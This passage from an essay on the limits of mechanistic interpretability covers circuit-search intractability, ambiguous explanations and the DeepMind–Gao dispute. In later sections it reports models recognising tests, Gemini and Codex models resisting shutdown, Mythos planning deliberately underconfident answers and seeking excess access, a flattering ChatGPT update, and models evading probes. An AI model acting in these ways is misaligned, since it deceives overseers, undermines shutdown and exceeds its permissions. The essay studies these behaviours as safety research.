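Most researchers have a less strict target in mind than an explanation that fits in a paragraph. Programmers can check any part of a large program without remembering the rest, and Olah hoped in 2023 that features and circuits would allow the same for networks. A complete account could then be very long and still be understandable, provided that people can understand each part separately.

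Lucius Bushnaq, whose team later decomposed the weights of a small language model, expects that such a division exists. He defended this view in *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability* (2023), a public debate with Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a critic of interpretability. Someone who recorded every transistor in a laptop's processor would have no good way to say which one belongs to the web browser, because transistors are the wrong units. Translating the record back into program code would reveal a browser, an operating system and other programs that hardly interact, each made of functions that make sense on their own. Bushnaq thinks neurons are like the transistors, and that circuits look complicated because researchers describe them in terms of neurons and attention heads.

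His main evidence is that networks generalize. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. If someone fitted a polynomial with that many coefficients to the same text, it would use all of them to store the data and would do horribly on anything new. GPT-3 does well on new text, so Bushnaq concludes that its algorithm must have a shorter description than its weights. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of learning, gives one reason why this is possible. In the function

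y = a·b·x

there are two weights, a and b, but only their product matters. All the pairs that multiply to 6 compute the same thing, so the function is only as complex as one with a single weight. Large networks have many such redundancies.

This partly answers Hinton's point. The fast Fourier transform, an efficient way to split a signal into waves, was once unknown, and Bushnaq expects language models to contain other algorithms that nobody has discovered yet. But his argument shows only that some of the terabyte is redundant. A description a hundred times shorter would still take up ten gigabytes, about as much as the text of 10,000 long books. A short description can also be hard to read, as a compressed file is.

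Perhaps a machine could work with an explanation too large for any person to understand. ARC already works on this assumption, and allows an explanation to be as large as the network. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, who favors the ambitious approach, also hoped that researchers could automate much of the work. Using a machine addresses the problem of size, but gives up the requirement that a person understand the result. People would have to rely on tests of the machine's explanation, such as ARC's comparison with random sampling.

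### Comparisons with brains

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare AI models to other complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through weak connections. Meteorologists don't track individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision by adding up the contributions of neurons. People often can't explain even their own choices, such as why they took one parking space rather than the one next to it. Removing a whole layer from a model often changes its behavior little, which suggests to Hendrycks and Hiscott that the organization matters more than any single part.

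In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be much easier to understand than living things, which biologists are still working to explain. He accepts that current methods may be the wrong ones, but sees this as a reason to look for better ones.

The part about design is weaker than it sounds, because training, rather than a designer, produces the mechanisms. But the advantage in access is real, because a neuroscientist can record only some of the neurons in a living brain and can't rerun the same moment with one connection changed.

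But *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) cites a case from neuroscience in which access to the full wiring was not enough. Scientists have mapped all 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and the connections between them, yet the map alone did not explain how the nervous system produces the worm's behavior. The map is less informative than a neural network's weights, since it doesn't give the strength and sign of every connection. Even so, the case shows that a complete list of parts can leave the most interesting questions open.

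He and colleagues recommend a scheme from the neuroscientist David Marr, who separated three levels at which one can explain a system. A cash register illustrates them:

- At the computational level, the register adds prices.
- At the algorithmic level, it might add decimal digits from right to left and carry the tens.
- At the level of implementation, it might use gears or silicon chips.

One argument is that explaining a network requires understanding its task, its algorithm and how the network implements that algorithm, and that interpretability researchers have concentrated on the last. Studying feathers without aerodynamics wouldn't explain how birds fly. This argues against working only from the weights upward, but it doesn't show that work at all three levels would fail. The research on modular addition fits this scheme well, since researchers knew the task, found the algorithm, and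 only later worked out how the ReLUs implement it.

### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

Perfect access might not be enough for complete understanding. In *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, a conference talk about explaining minds through their circuits, Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) argued that finding the right circuit could take an impossible amount of computation even if every practical obstacle disappeared.

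Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, worked out how much computation many versions of circuit search require in multilayer perceptrons. In a typical version, the goal is to find the smallest circuit that gives the same output as the whole network on a given input. A computer can easily test one candidate by running it, but a network with 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰¹, which is too many to test.

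A simple example shows why there may be no fast way to find the smallest circuit in a network. In this example, the output neuron fires only if all 50 neurons in the middle layer fire, and each of those 50 fires if at least one neuron on its own short list in the first layer does. The smallest circuit keeps as few first-layer neurons as possible while leaving every middle neuron with at least one from its list. Choosing those neurons is known as the hitting set problem, so a program that always found the smallest circuit would also solve hitting set. Computer scientists know of no method that solves every case of that problem quickly.

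Adolfi and colleagues proved that many circuit searches are intractable, meaning that no method can solve every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. This holds if P ≠ NP, as nearly all computer scientists believe. Many of the searches stay intractable even when certain features of the network or circuit are kept small, and when an approximate answer would do. Finding a circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking one candidate can take too long.

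Some kinds of circuit are easier to find. A quasi-minimal circuit gives the right output and contains at least one part that it can't do without. If a network's parts are removed one at a time in a fixed order, some single removal must break it, because the whole network works and an empty one doesn't. The parts left just before that removal form a quasi-minimal circuit. Binary search, which halves the range to check with each test, finds such a removal among 1,000 parts in about ten tests. The circuit can still include hundreds of parts that do nothing useful.

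These worst-case results mean that every fast method fails on some network, which could be one that nobody would ever train. Computers routinely solve scheduling and chip-design problems that are intractable in the worst case, because the problems that come up in practice have structure that a program can exploit. Trained networks have structure too. To show that trained networks are hard to analyze on average, someone would need a mathematical description of the networks that training produces, and nobody has one.

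The results do rule out a general guarantee that a fast search will return the smallest circuit. This is already a practical problem, since only one of six published circuits passed a statistical test for superfluous parts. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automatic methods with provable guarantees.

Finding the smallest circuit also matters less for complete reverse-engineering than for a study of one behavior, because an account of the whole network can be faithful without being the shortest possible. The proofs assume that the search starts from a trained network, whereas ARC hopes to build its explanations during training, when each step changes the weights only slightly.

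### More than one valid explanation

Suppose the search succeeds and returns several explanations. This can happen even in a network with two hidden neurons. The following network outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1:

h₁ = ReLU(a + b)

h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1)

output = h₁ − 2h₂

Any output above one half counts as a 1, and anything lower counts as a 0.

One could interpret the network as counting, where h₁ is the number of inputs that are on and h₂ cancels the count when it reaches 2. One could also interpret it as using logic, where h₁ represents whether at least one input is on, h₂ represents whether both are, and the output is 1 if h₁ is true and h₂ is false.

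Both accounts give the right answer for all four possible inputs, and both pass an activation-swapping test. In the logical account, h₁ = 1 and h₁ = 2 mean the same thing, so swapping one for the other should not change the network's answer. If only one input is on, the swap changes the output from 1 to 2, which still counts as a 1. If both are on, it changes the output from 0 to −1, which still counts as a 0.

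In 2025, researchers exhaustively listed the candidate explanations of small networks that compute logical functions and found many that were equally valid by the usual criteria. Several circuits could reproduce the same behavior, and a single circuit could fit several algorithms. This happened whether they looked for a circuit first and then interpreted it, or started with an algorithm and looked for it in the network.

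In larger networks, the circuit that a search finds depends on the examples it uses. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples with others that mean the same thing, or adding or removing a few, can produce a substantially different circuit. It cites a 2025 result in which one search method found markedly different circuits in transformers after the prompts were paraphrased. *Certified Circuits* offers guarantees that a circuit will stay the same when the examples change, but a method could still return the same wrong circuit every time.

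How much this matters depends on why the explanations differ. The counting and logical accounts describe the same mechanism at different levels of precision. A stricter test that compared the exact outputs, 1 with 2 and 0 with −1, would rule out the logical account but not the counting one. The dispute over permutation networks also progressed when a third team found structure that neither account included and set a harder test.

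Other differences come from explaining only part of a network. If a network contains two circuits that do the same job, a study that looks for one sufficient circuit can find either. A complete account would have to include both, so there would be no choice between them. Searches that use a small set of examples can also allow more than one explanation, because they don't test inputs outside the set.

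Some ambiguity will probably remain. Two programs can compute the same thing by the same steps but use different names and divide the work into different functions, and a programmer who understood either would understand the computation. Non-uniqueness is therefore a strong argument against calling any explanation the only correct one, but a weaker argument against complete reverse-engineering. The objection becomes serious if two explanations pass every available test but differ on something that matters, such as whether the model is planning ahead.

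A mathematician who commented on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* suggested that researchers might be able to divide all the relevant data into small regions and explain the network in each, yet find no single explanation that holds everywhere. Together, the explanations would cover every input, but people would also need to know which one applies to a new input and whether anything goes wrong at the boundaries between regions.

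### Ruling out hidden structure

Another commenter on the same post argued that even one fully reliable answer about a model requires knowing about all of it. For example, if researchers found a circuit that makes a model refuse requests for malware, they could be sure the model would always refuse only if they also knew that nothing else in the network ever overrides that circuit.

The commenter considered three versions of the goal and rejected the first two as unattainable:

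- *One person can answer any question about the model, without handing the question to another system.* The world is very detailed, AI models absorb much of that detail, and nobody can hold it all in their head.
- *A person can answer any particular question, given a lot of time.* This person only has to learn the details that bear on the question. But to answer perfectly, they must also show that no hidden structure in the rest of the model would change the answer, which brings all the detail back.
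- *A person can give answers that fall short of proof but are much more reliable than those from pragmatic methods.* The commenter had once been more hopeful about this, but had come to think that self-repair and heads that work against the right answer make it hard in practice. They also asked why anyone would call such a modest goal ambitious.

The argument about perfect answers is convincing for claims that a model will never do something. ARC gave up on formal guarantees for large networks for much the same reason. The argument is less convincing for claims that a mechanism exists, because researchers can test a mechanism directly, as they did with the Texas features.

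Researchers can also rule out hidden structure without understanding every detail if they can show that the unexplained remainder, taken as a whole, has too little effect to change the answer. So far this has worked only in very small networks. The bounds that Gross and colleagues proved loosened quickly, and the decomposition from Bushnaq's team failed against a strong adversary.

The third version differs from pragmatic interpretability in substance, not only in name. A pragmatic method has to work on its task. An approximate account of the whole network also has to explain how well the network performs, which anyone can check by comparing the account's estimates with random sampling. An account that passed this test would be far more ambitious than a good probe, even if it did not formally prove anything.

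### A long tail of heuristics

The unexplained remainder may be large because much of it has no simple explanation. Google DeepMind's interpretability team suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which determines the main qualities of their behavior, and a long tail of increasingly messy and obscure rules of thumb that also matter for performance. The team thinks researchers have succeeded by studying the legible structure and have made little progress on the rest.

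A made-up example shows how such a tail would prevent a complete explanation. Suppose a model has a million heuristics, and each one's contribution to performance is inversely proportional to its rank, so that the tenth contributes a tenth as much as the first. The top 1,000 would account for about 52% of the total, but reaching 90% would take about 240,000.

Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that a summary of the main features leaves these cases out. Risks often arise in unusual cases, so an explanation that omits them is less useful for safety. In the 2023 debate, Segerie made the same point about language. Linguists have worked for decades to describe its structure, and their descriptions are still incomplete. People soon find counterexamples to any definition of an everyday concept, such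 as "a human is a featherless biped".

Bushnaq replied that some of the tail is stored data. A chess program may have memorized how to play certain endgames, and a language model may have memorized the name of an actor's mother. Researchers can set such facts aside as a database and explain only what triggers a lookup. This works for separate facts, but heuristics that act together are harder to set aside, because the effect of each depends on which others are active.

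The evidence so far differs between small mathematical networks and language models. In the modular-addition network, the unexplained remainder was harmful noise. In the language model that Bushnaq's team decomposed, performance fell sharply when only the necessary components were active, so those components missed something useful. That result doesn't show whether the missing part is messy or the method failed to find its structure. Larger sparse autoencoders recover concepts that smaller ones left in the error, which suggests that part of that error has structure.

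One way to separate these possibilities is to plot how much performance an account explains against its length. If there is a long tail, gains should be slow and steady, and each should require adding much more to the account than the last. If researchers have been using the wrong units, a better method should suddenly allow a much shorter account to explain more.

Researchers should also test parts chosen at random, because the parts they pick are likely to be the legible ones. Gao conceded in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that random neurons and connections in his sparse models are generally not nearly as interpretable as those in the circuits his team isolated. Most of the single weights that Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim sampled from one of these models also failed their strictest test. A long tail predicts both findings, though some weights may have failed because the descriptions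 were too narrow. The evidence would be stronger if the pass rate stayed low with much more expressive descriptions.

A third test would compare several networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. If they all contained the same obscure heuristics, the heuristics would probably reflect something in the data, and researchers could reuse one explanation across the networks. If each network had its own heuristics, researchers would have to explain them separately for every network.

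DeepMind's team is willing to leave the tail unexplained and would accept methods that ignore it or put a limit on its effects. Such methods may be enough for many safety tasks, but accepting them means giving up on complete reverse-engineering.

### Computation outside a single pass

Almost all existing methods explain how a network turns one text into one prediction. But current models often write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and they search the web or run programs as they work. DeepMind's team says these extra steps make the algorithm that researchers have to explain much more complex, and lists this among its reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering is far out of reach.

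At each step, a program picks the next word at random according to the network's probabilities, and the network reads that word before it continues. If a model has two plausible ways to continue at each of 100 points, it can take more than 10³⁰ different paths. Standard techniques for estimating how a small change in an activation would affect the final answer also don't work across the random choice, because a small change either leaves the chosen word the same or replaces it with another. When the model uses a tool, part of the computation happens outside its weights, in a program or on a website. Potts's description of networks as closed and deterministic fits a single pass much better than a system like this.

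However, the weights are the same at every step. Given the finished text, a transformer can recompute all its activations in one pass, and only the random choices and the tools' replies come from outside. So a complete account of the network would still apply to every step. But the relevant inputs now include long texts that the model wrote itself, which makes it harder for an account to cover them all, and methods that work on short prompts may not work on these texts.

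Reasoning may also add less to the network than its length suggests. Researchers supervised by members of DeepMind's team compared a reasoning model with the base model it was trained from. The two models' predictions differed greatly at only a few points, mainly at the start of sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the model goes back to reconsider. The researchers then had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to decide when to go back, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. Apparently, the base model could already do much of the reasoning but was bad at detecting when to reconsider.

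Developers may also change the design of the models. Gao expects artificial general intelligence to look very different from current models, and sees this as a reason to seek understanding deep enough to carry over. DeepMind's team thinks that if such systems arrive soon, the first dangerous ones will probably look fairly similar to today's. It also says that much of what interpretability researchers do doesn't transfer well between designs, although superposition has remained relevant for years. The problem would become much harder if models came to reason in lists of numbers instead of words, because researchers would lose the readable text between steps. The team considers it extremely important to detect deception in such models, but is too unsure what they will look like to study the problem productively now.

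## Whether the goal is worth the bet

None of these arguments proves that complete reverse-engineering is impossible. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind said it couldn't rule out success with enough time and investment, and Leo Gao admitted in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that the goal might be out of reach. Their dispute in December 2025 was about what researchers should do without knowing whether the goal can be reached.

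### DeepMind's change of direction

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, already thought the ambitious version of the field was probably dead when he recorded an interview with Robert Wiblin in July 2025. He saw no way to understand models deeply and reliably before competition pushed companies to deploy human-level systems. He had once given interpretability a low chance of being hugely important, but now gave it a high chance of being moderately important, as one imperfect safeguard among several.

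In December the team called complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and said that interpretability can be useful without it. It argued that one more researcher would probably do more good working on safety problems in current models. It also wanted people to judge ambitious research, like any other approach, by how much it helps with tasks, and expected this view to be more controversial.

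Under the new approach, researchers choose a goal for future systems, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests, and then look for a proxy task on today's models that would show progress toward it. DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's effort to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from noticing tests. The model's rate of misaligned behavior in Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because the model had become much better at recognizing them. When researchers subtracted the direction they had found using two prompts, the rate rose to about 8%. The day after DeepMind's announcement, Nanda said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that ambitious reverse-engineering was basically useless for this problem.

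A proxy task can also test understanding. In one of DeepMind's examples, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. Another option is to write inputs that should cause a model to make mistakes if an explanation of it is right. Gao's team had already done something like this when it used its account of the bracket circuit to predict which lists the model would get wrong.

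But DeepMind also wants the task to be clearly connected to the safety of advanced AI. It holds work on tiny models such as GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because the quirks of tiny models may not appear in larger ones. Gao's team would therefore have to explain why closing brackets in a small sparse model is relevant to future systems.

### Gao's case

Gao published his reply on 5 December as his personal opinion, not necessarily that of OpenAI's interpretability team. He mainly argued that measures such as explanation simulation and causal scrubbing already give researchers good feedback on the ambitious approach. No method is close to a perfect score on them, and every method still scores zero on the strictest measures. He expects researchers to replace these measures as they find flaws, much as they have with benchmarks of AI capabilities.

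The next milestone he proposed is an interpretable GPT-1, a model about as capable as the language model OpenAI released in 2018. Researchers would design better measures and then use them to improve their methods. Studying the resulting model might reveal patterns that recur throughout the network, which would make the methods more efficient and help researchers build an interpretable GPT-2. Weight-sparse training is far too expensive for leading models, but it can still be valuable under this plan because its purpose is to show researchers what to look for.

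Gao regards researchers' reluctance to use stricter tests as a social problem. Suppose one paper reports that a circuit recovers 90% of a model's performance on an easy test, and another reports 35% on a hard one. The second paper's explanation may be better even though its result looks worse.

### What a score of zero can show

A measure on which every method scores zero shows that the field has a long way to go, but it can't show which of two methods is better. For example, a test might require that a method's explanations can replace an entire model without any loss of performance. A method that explains 5% of the model would fail, and so would one that explains 40%, so a researcher who improved a method from 5% to 40% would see no change in the score.

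So the useful feedback has to come from weaker measures, as Gao acknowledges. Researchers would improve their methods on a measure that gives scores above zero, then move to a stricter one. Improvement on these measures shows progress toward complete understanding only if methods that do well on one measure also tend to do well on the next.

The evidence is mixed. The circuits from Gao's team had far fewer parts than the indirect object circuit and passed a somewhat stricter ablation test. But when Drori pruned sparse models to find the smallest accurate circuits, some of them used rules that the full model didn't. Similarly, DeepMind's sparse autoencoders got better at reconstructing activations without becoming as useful as the team had hoped. In both cases, progress on the weaker measure was a poor guide to what the researchers wanted to know.

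Researchers can also keep the test strict and make the network smaller. ARC does this when it compares its methods with random sampling. Its methods pass this test for the network with 32 parameters but not for the one with 432. But success on small networks might not carry over to large ones, just as success on weak measures might not carry over to strict ones.

The comparison with capabilities research is only partly convincing. A model that does better on a programming benchmark can usually write better code for real users, so developers can check whether the benchmark measures something worthwhile. They also found that models with lower loss did better on many different tasks. Nobody has shown that a higher faithfulness score brings such wide benefits. By insisting on practical tasks, DeepMind is asking for that evidence.

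Gao is right that the existing measures leave a lot of room for improvement. These measures can help researchers choose between methods, but they are much less useful for deciding whether to abandon the goal, because scores could rise for years and then level off far short of complete understanding. Researchers might not be able to predict this from the early results.

### A small chance of a large payoff

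Another objection is that the ambitious approach may be useful only if it succeeds almost completely. Wiblin suggested to Nanda that even if researchers understood 90% or 99% of a model, deception could still be in the part they didn't understand. In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue, one participant thought the field was far from ambitious success, and probably also far from being useful, because explanations captured so little of models' performance.

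To see what the objection depends on, suppose a researcher can choose between a pragmatic project with a guaranteed gain of 1 and an ambitious project that gains 50 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails (the numbers are invented). A project's expected gain is the average it would yield over many such choices.

| Project | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Pragmatic, certain gain of 1 | 1 |
| Ambitious, 3% chance of 50 | 1.5 |
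| Ambitious, 1% chance of 50 | 0.5 |
| Ambitious, 3% chance of 50, but half of the successes come too late | 0.75 |
| Ambitious, 1% chance of 50 and 30% chance of a partial success worth 2 | 1.1 |

The better choice changes at a 2% chance of success, and nobody can estimate the real odds precisely enough to tell 1% from 3%. High variance alone isn't a reason to reject the ambitious project. The 3% bet is better than the 1% bet even though its results vary more (a standard deviation of about 8.5, compared with about 5).

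DeepMind's choice depends heavily on the deadline. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. It particularly values results within two to five years, because it thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) could arrive that soon and that it can have the most influence in cases where AGI does.

The team also concedes that ambitious research has already produced useful tools, so a failed attempt may still produce something useful. The gain from pragmatic work isn't certain either. Gao argues that many pragmatic methods will definitely stop working at some point, and that their users are only hoping they will last long enough. If such a project has a 50% chance of becoming useless before it matters, its expected gain falls to 0.5, the same as the 1% bet.

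Paul Christiano, ARC's founder, gave odds for a similar bet in *Returning to ARC*, when he came back to lead the organization in August 2026. He gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. Overall, he thought ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

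Christiano's estimate rests on two assumptions. The first, which he thinks is very likely, is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that explaining a behavior isn't much harder than producing it. Mathematicians discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and could explain them by hand. Training now finds far more complex behavior automatically, and ARC hopes that a similar automatic search can find the explanations.

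He also thinks that if ARC's approach fails, there is a significant chance that ARC will know within six to twelve months. An early warning greatly reduces the time lost when a long shot fails. Suppose the 1% bet takes three years, but a reliable check after the first year shows whether it will fail. A researcher who stops then can still do two years of pragmatic work, worth about 0.67. This raises the expected gain from 0.5 to about 1.16 (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 0.67), which is more than the certain gain of 1. Gao's measures would be more persuasive if they included a similar check, such as a result that would convince him to stop.

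### One researcher and a whole field

A bet can be worth funding even if most researchers shouldn't join it. Suppose 100 researchers could each produce a gain of 1 through pragmatic work, and complete understanding would be worth 5,000. If the first ten people to work on complete understanding create a 1% chance of success, their expected gain is 50, or 5 each. If the other 90 raise that chance only to 1.5%, they add 25, or less than 0.3 each. The field should then support the first ten and advise the rest to do pragmatic work instead.

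This is close to DeepMind's position. Its claim is about what one more researcher should do, and the team agrees that some of the field should ideally follow curiosity without practical aims, though its members disagree about how much of the field. The team suspects that too many people already do curiosity-driven research, because many researchers enjoy it most, but finds it hard to tell whether too many are working on complete reverse-engineering in particular.

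The field is small. Goodfire, which sells its interpretability work and so has a stake in the answer, guessed in *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025) that fewer than 150 people worked on the subject full-time. Nanda put the number at a couple of hundred, and thought the field was probably too popular compared with other AI safety research. Even the doubtful participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* thought the field deserved some resources.

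The chance of success also depends on whether the attempts would fail for the same reason. Ten independent projects, each with a 3% chance of success, have a 26% chance of producing at least one success. If all ten depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may have hardly more chance than one, which is a reason to fund different methods. In the discussion of Gao's post, the commenter who called complete understanding unattainable still wanted most of the ambitious projects to continue, because they seemed especially likely to give researchers new abilities and many seemed likely to remain relevant to very different AI systems.

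### What deeper understanding would add

Gao's main practical argument is an analogy with debugging software. A programmer who doesn't know why a program fails can add commands that print a few values, run it again and guess. Each run reveals little, and the resulting picture can be misleading. A debugger lets the programmer stop the program and inspect everything, which often exposes wrong assumptions they didn't know they were making. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help most when different explanations predict the same outward behavior. For example, a model secretly working against its developers may behave as well in tests as an honest one.

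Goodfire gives the example of an April 2025 update that made ChatGPT extremely flattering. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that something was off before the release. Goodfire argues that a better view of the model's internals might have helped OpenAI turn that impression into a specific diagnosis.

In DeepMind's counterexample, simple methods were enough. Its researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of math problems and told it that the computer would shut down before it finished them. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown program, even when it was instructed to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated that allowing the shutdown did, it always complied. They had planned to use more complicated methods but stopped because they no longer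 needed them. In later tests by another group, however, some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction.

Both sides can cite the Sonnet 4.5 result. A crude method exposed a problem that Anthropic's standard tests had missed. But DeepMind noted that the subtracted direction might also contain concepts related to misalignment, so removing it could have caused some of the bad behavior instead of revealing it. The team doesn't think this happened. To settle the question, researchers would need to know more about what the direction represents, and Gao wants a debugger for this kind of problem.

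Simple detectors may also stop working once developers train against them. Suppose developers penalize a model whenever a probe detects that it is planning to cheat. Training may then produce a model that still cheats but represents its plans in a form the probe doesn't detect. One commenter on Gao's post argued that this limits how useful pragmatic interpretability can become. A more complete account of the model might let developers find and fix the cause of the cheating, and it might be harder to evade.

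That would be a major advantage, but nobody has demonstrated it. A complete account of one model could also become outdated after further training, so researchers would need to produce new accounts quickly enough to keep up.

### Curiosity and two-week checks

Some critics thought DeepMind's emphasis on payoffs would discourage the most important discoveries. In the discussion of its announcement, one commenter argued that nobody can predict how the greatest breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin couldn't have said how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Another commenter answered that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both can be right, since a few discoveries may account for much of the value even if most useful work is incremental.

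David Bau, who runs an interpretability research group, replied with a historical argument at a workshop that month. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) defends research without an immediate use through the story of Venetian glassmaking. He thought the changes in Murano's glassworks in the 17th century closely resembled the present moment in interpretability.

DeepMind's researchers follow their curiosity for a fixed time, often two weeks, and then look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real. If they can't find one, they usually move on. They also try the easiest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's reasoning, to counter researchers' tendency to prefer elaborate techniques that may work no better.

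A strict version of this rule might have stopped one of the projects the team cites as an example. Researchers working with Jack Lindsey at Anthropic spent a month or two on the vague question of what the "assistant" character in a language model is. They eventually found a direction in the activations associated with that character, and only then could they test practical uses for it, such as making the model harder to trick into breaking its rules. DeepMind accepts that starting with a proxy task might have led nowhere, but it attributes the success to the researchers' unusually good judgment and early access to new models, which most people lack.

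The two-week limit is flexible. Researchers can continue if they see signs of progress, try another approach to the same problem, or set a longer limit where experiments take more time. The main disagreement is over what counts as a sign of progress. Gao would count an explanation that passes a stricter test of faithfulness, while DeepMind would want to know what people can do with the explanation.

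### Research by AI systems

AI systems could make success more likely by doing much of the research. The commenter who worried about training against detectors thought a research program should count as promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of AI labor. By this standard, a method might be promising even if a person using it needs a day to explain one small circuit. Goodfire was already using AI agents for interpretability research in 2025 and hoped they would help the field keep up with larger models.

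Automation helps the pragmatic side as well. Among the field's recent successes, DeepMind lists investigations that agents can carry out for researchers. Faster AI progress could also bring the deadline closer. If AI labor doubled the chance of eventual success from 3% to 6% but also halved the chance that success would come in time, the overall chance of timely success would not change.

Christiano expects AI to help a great deal but doesn't think researchers can leave the problem for later. If current safety methods fail, he expects the following months or years to be chaotic, with too few people able to judge new ideas. AI systems might still produce conceptual research that looks good but isn't, and people might struggle to check it quickly. He therefore wants to prepare ambitious projects now, so that AI systems can take over well-defined parts of the work. In August 2026, ARC was hiring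 someone to lead its automation.

This makes good measures more important, because a system that generates thousands of explanations will also generate many wrong ones. A commenter on Christiano's announcement claimed to have calculated the accuracy of ARC's 432-parameter network exactly from its weights. The commenter kept the code private and offered as evidence a summary of it written by Fable, an Anthropic model. According to the summary, the calculated accuracy was 0.953019, identical to the figure from random sampling. An independent calculation would normally differ slightly from a random sample, so the match may mean that both figures came from the same samples. If so, ARC wouldn't count the result as a mechanistic estimate. Christiano had said in the same discussion that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models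 would be a huge milestone.

### Laboratories and critics in 2026

In practice, Anthropic used a mixture of partial methods in 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* (2026), an outsider's survey of the field, describes how the company examined its model Claude Mythos Preview. A probe indicated that the model recognized tests in 8% to 17% of cases. Anthropic also used an activation verbalizer, a second AI model trained to describe activations in plain English. In one test, Mythos came across the answers while exploring its computer. The verbalizer described a plan to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious, and Mythos did so.

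Such a description is useful to an investigator, but it is very different from reverse-engineering. The verbalizer is a second network that people don't understand. Nobody knows how it arrives at its descriptions, some of which are guesses.

Another result from the same investigation supports Gao's warning about changing a system without knowing how it works. Mythos sometimes tried to give itself more access to a computer than it was allowed, and sparse autoencoder features for security risks and unsafe code were active when it did. Anthropic tried blocking those features, which might have seemed like a solution, and the model became more aggressive, apparently because it had been using them to recognize risky actions and hold back. Anthropic discovered this with an ordinary experiment, as DeepMind would recommend, but a better understanding of what the features did might have allowed researchers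 to predict it.

Astral Codex Ten concluded that researchers had given up hope of finding one true technique, and that the field was starting to feel exciting again. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of DeepMind's announcement, broadly supported the change but warned that the more researchers optimize a proxy task, the less it may reflect the goal behind it. DeepMind had given a similar warning. For example, a lie detector might score well by catching models that openly write about lying, but still miss strategic deception.

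Christiano moved in the opposite direction from Nanda, returning to ARC to work on an ambitious theory. He considers both ARC's plan and traditional ambitious interpretability extremely hard, but thinks ARC's plan is more likely to succeed. He also said he understands why others prefer pragmatic work. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (September 2026) reported that he was joining OpenAI's board and its nonprofit's safety and security committee. The appointment gives a prominent supporter of ambitious research a role in overseeing a leading AI company, but it doesn't mean OpenAI has adopted ARC's approach.
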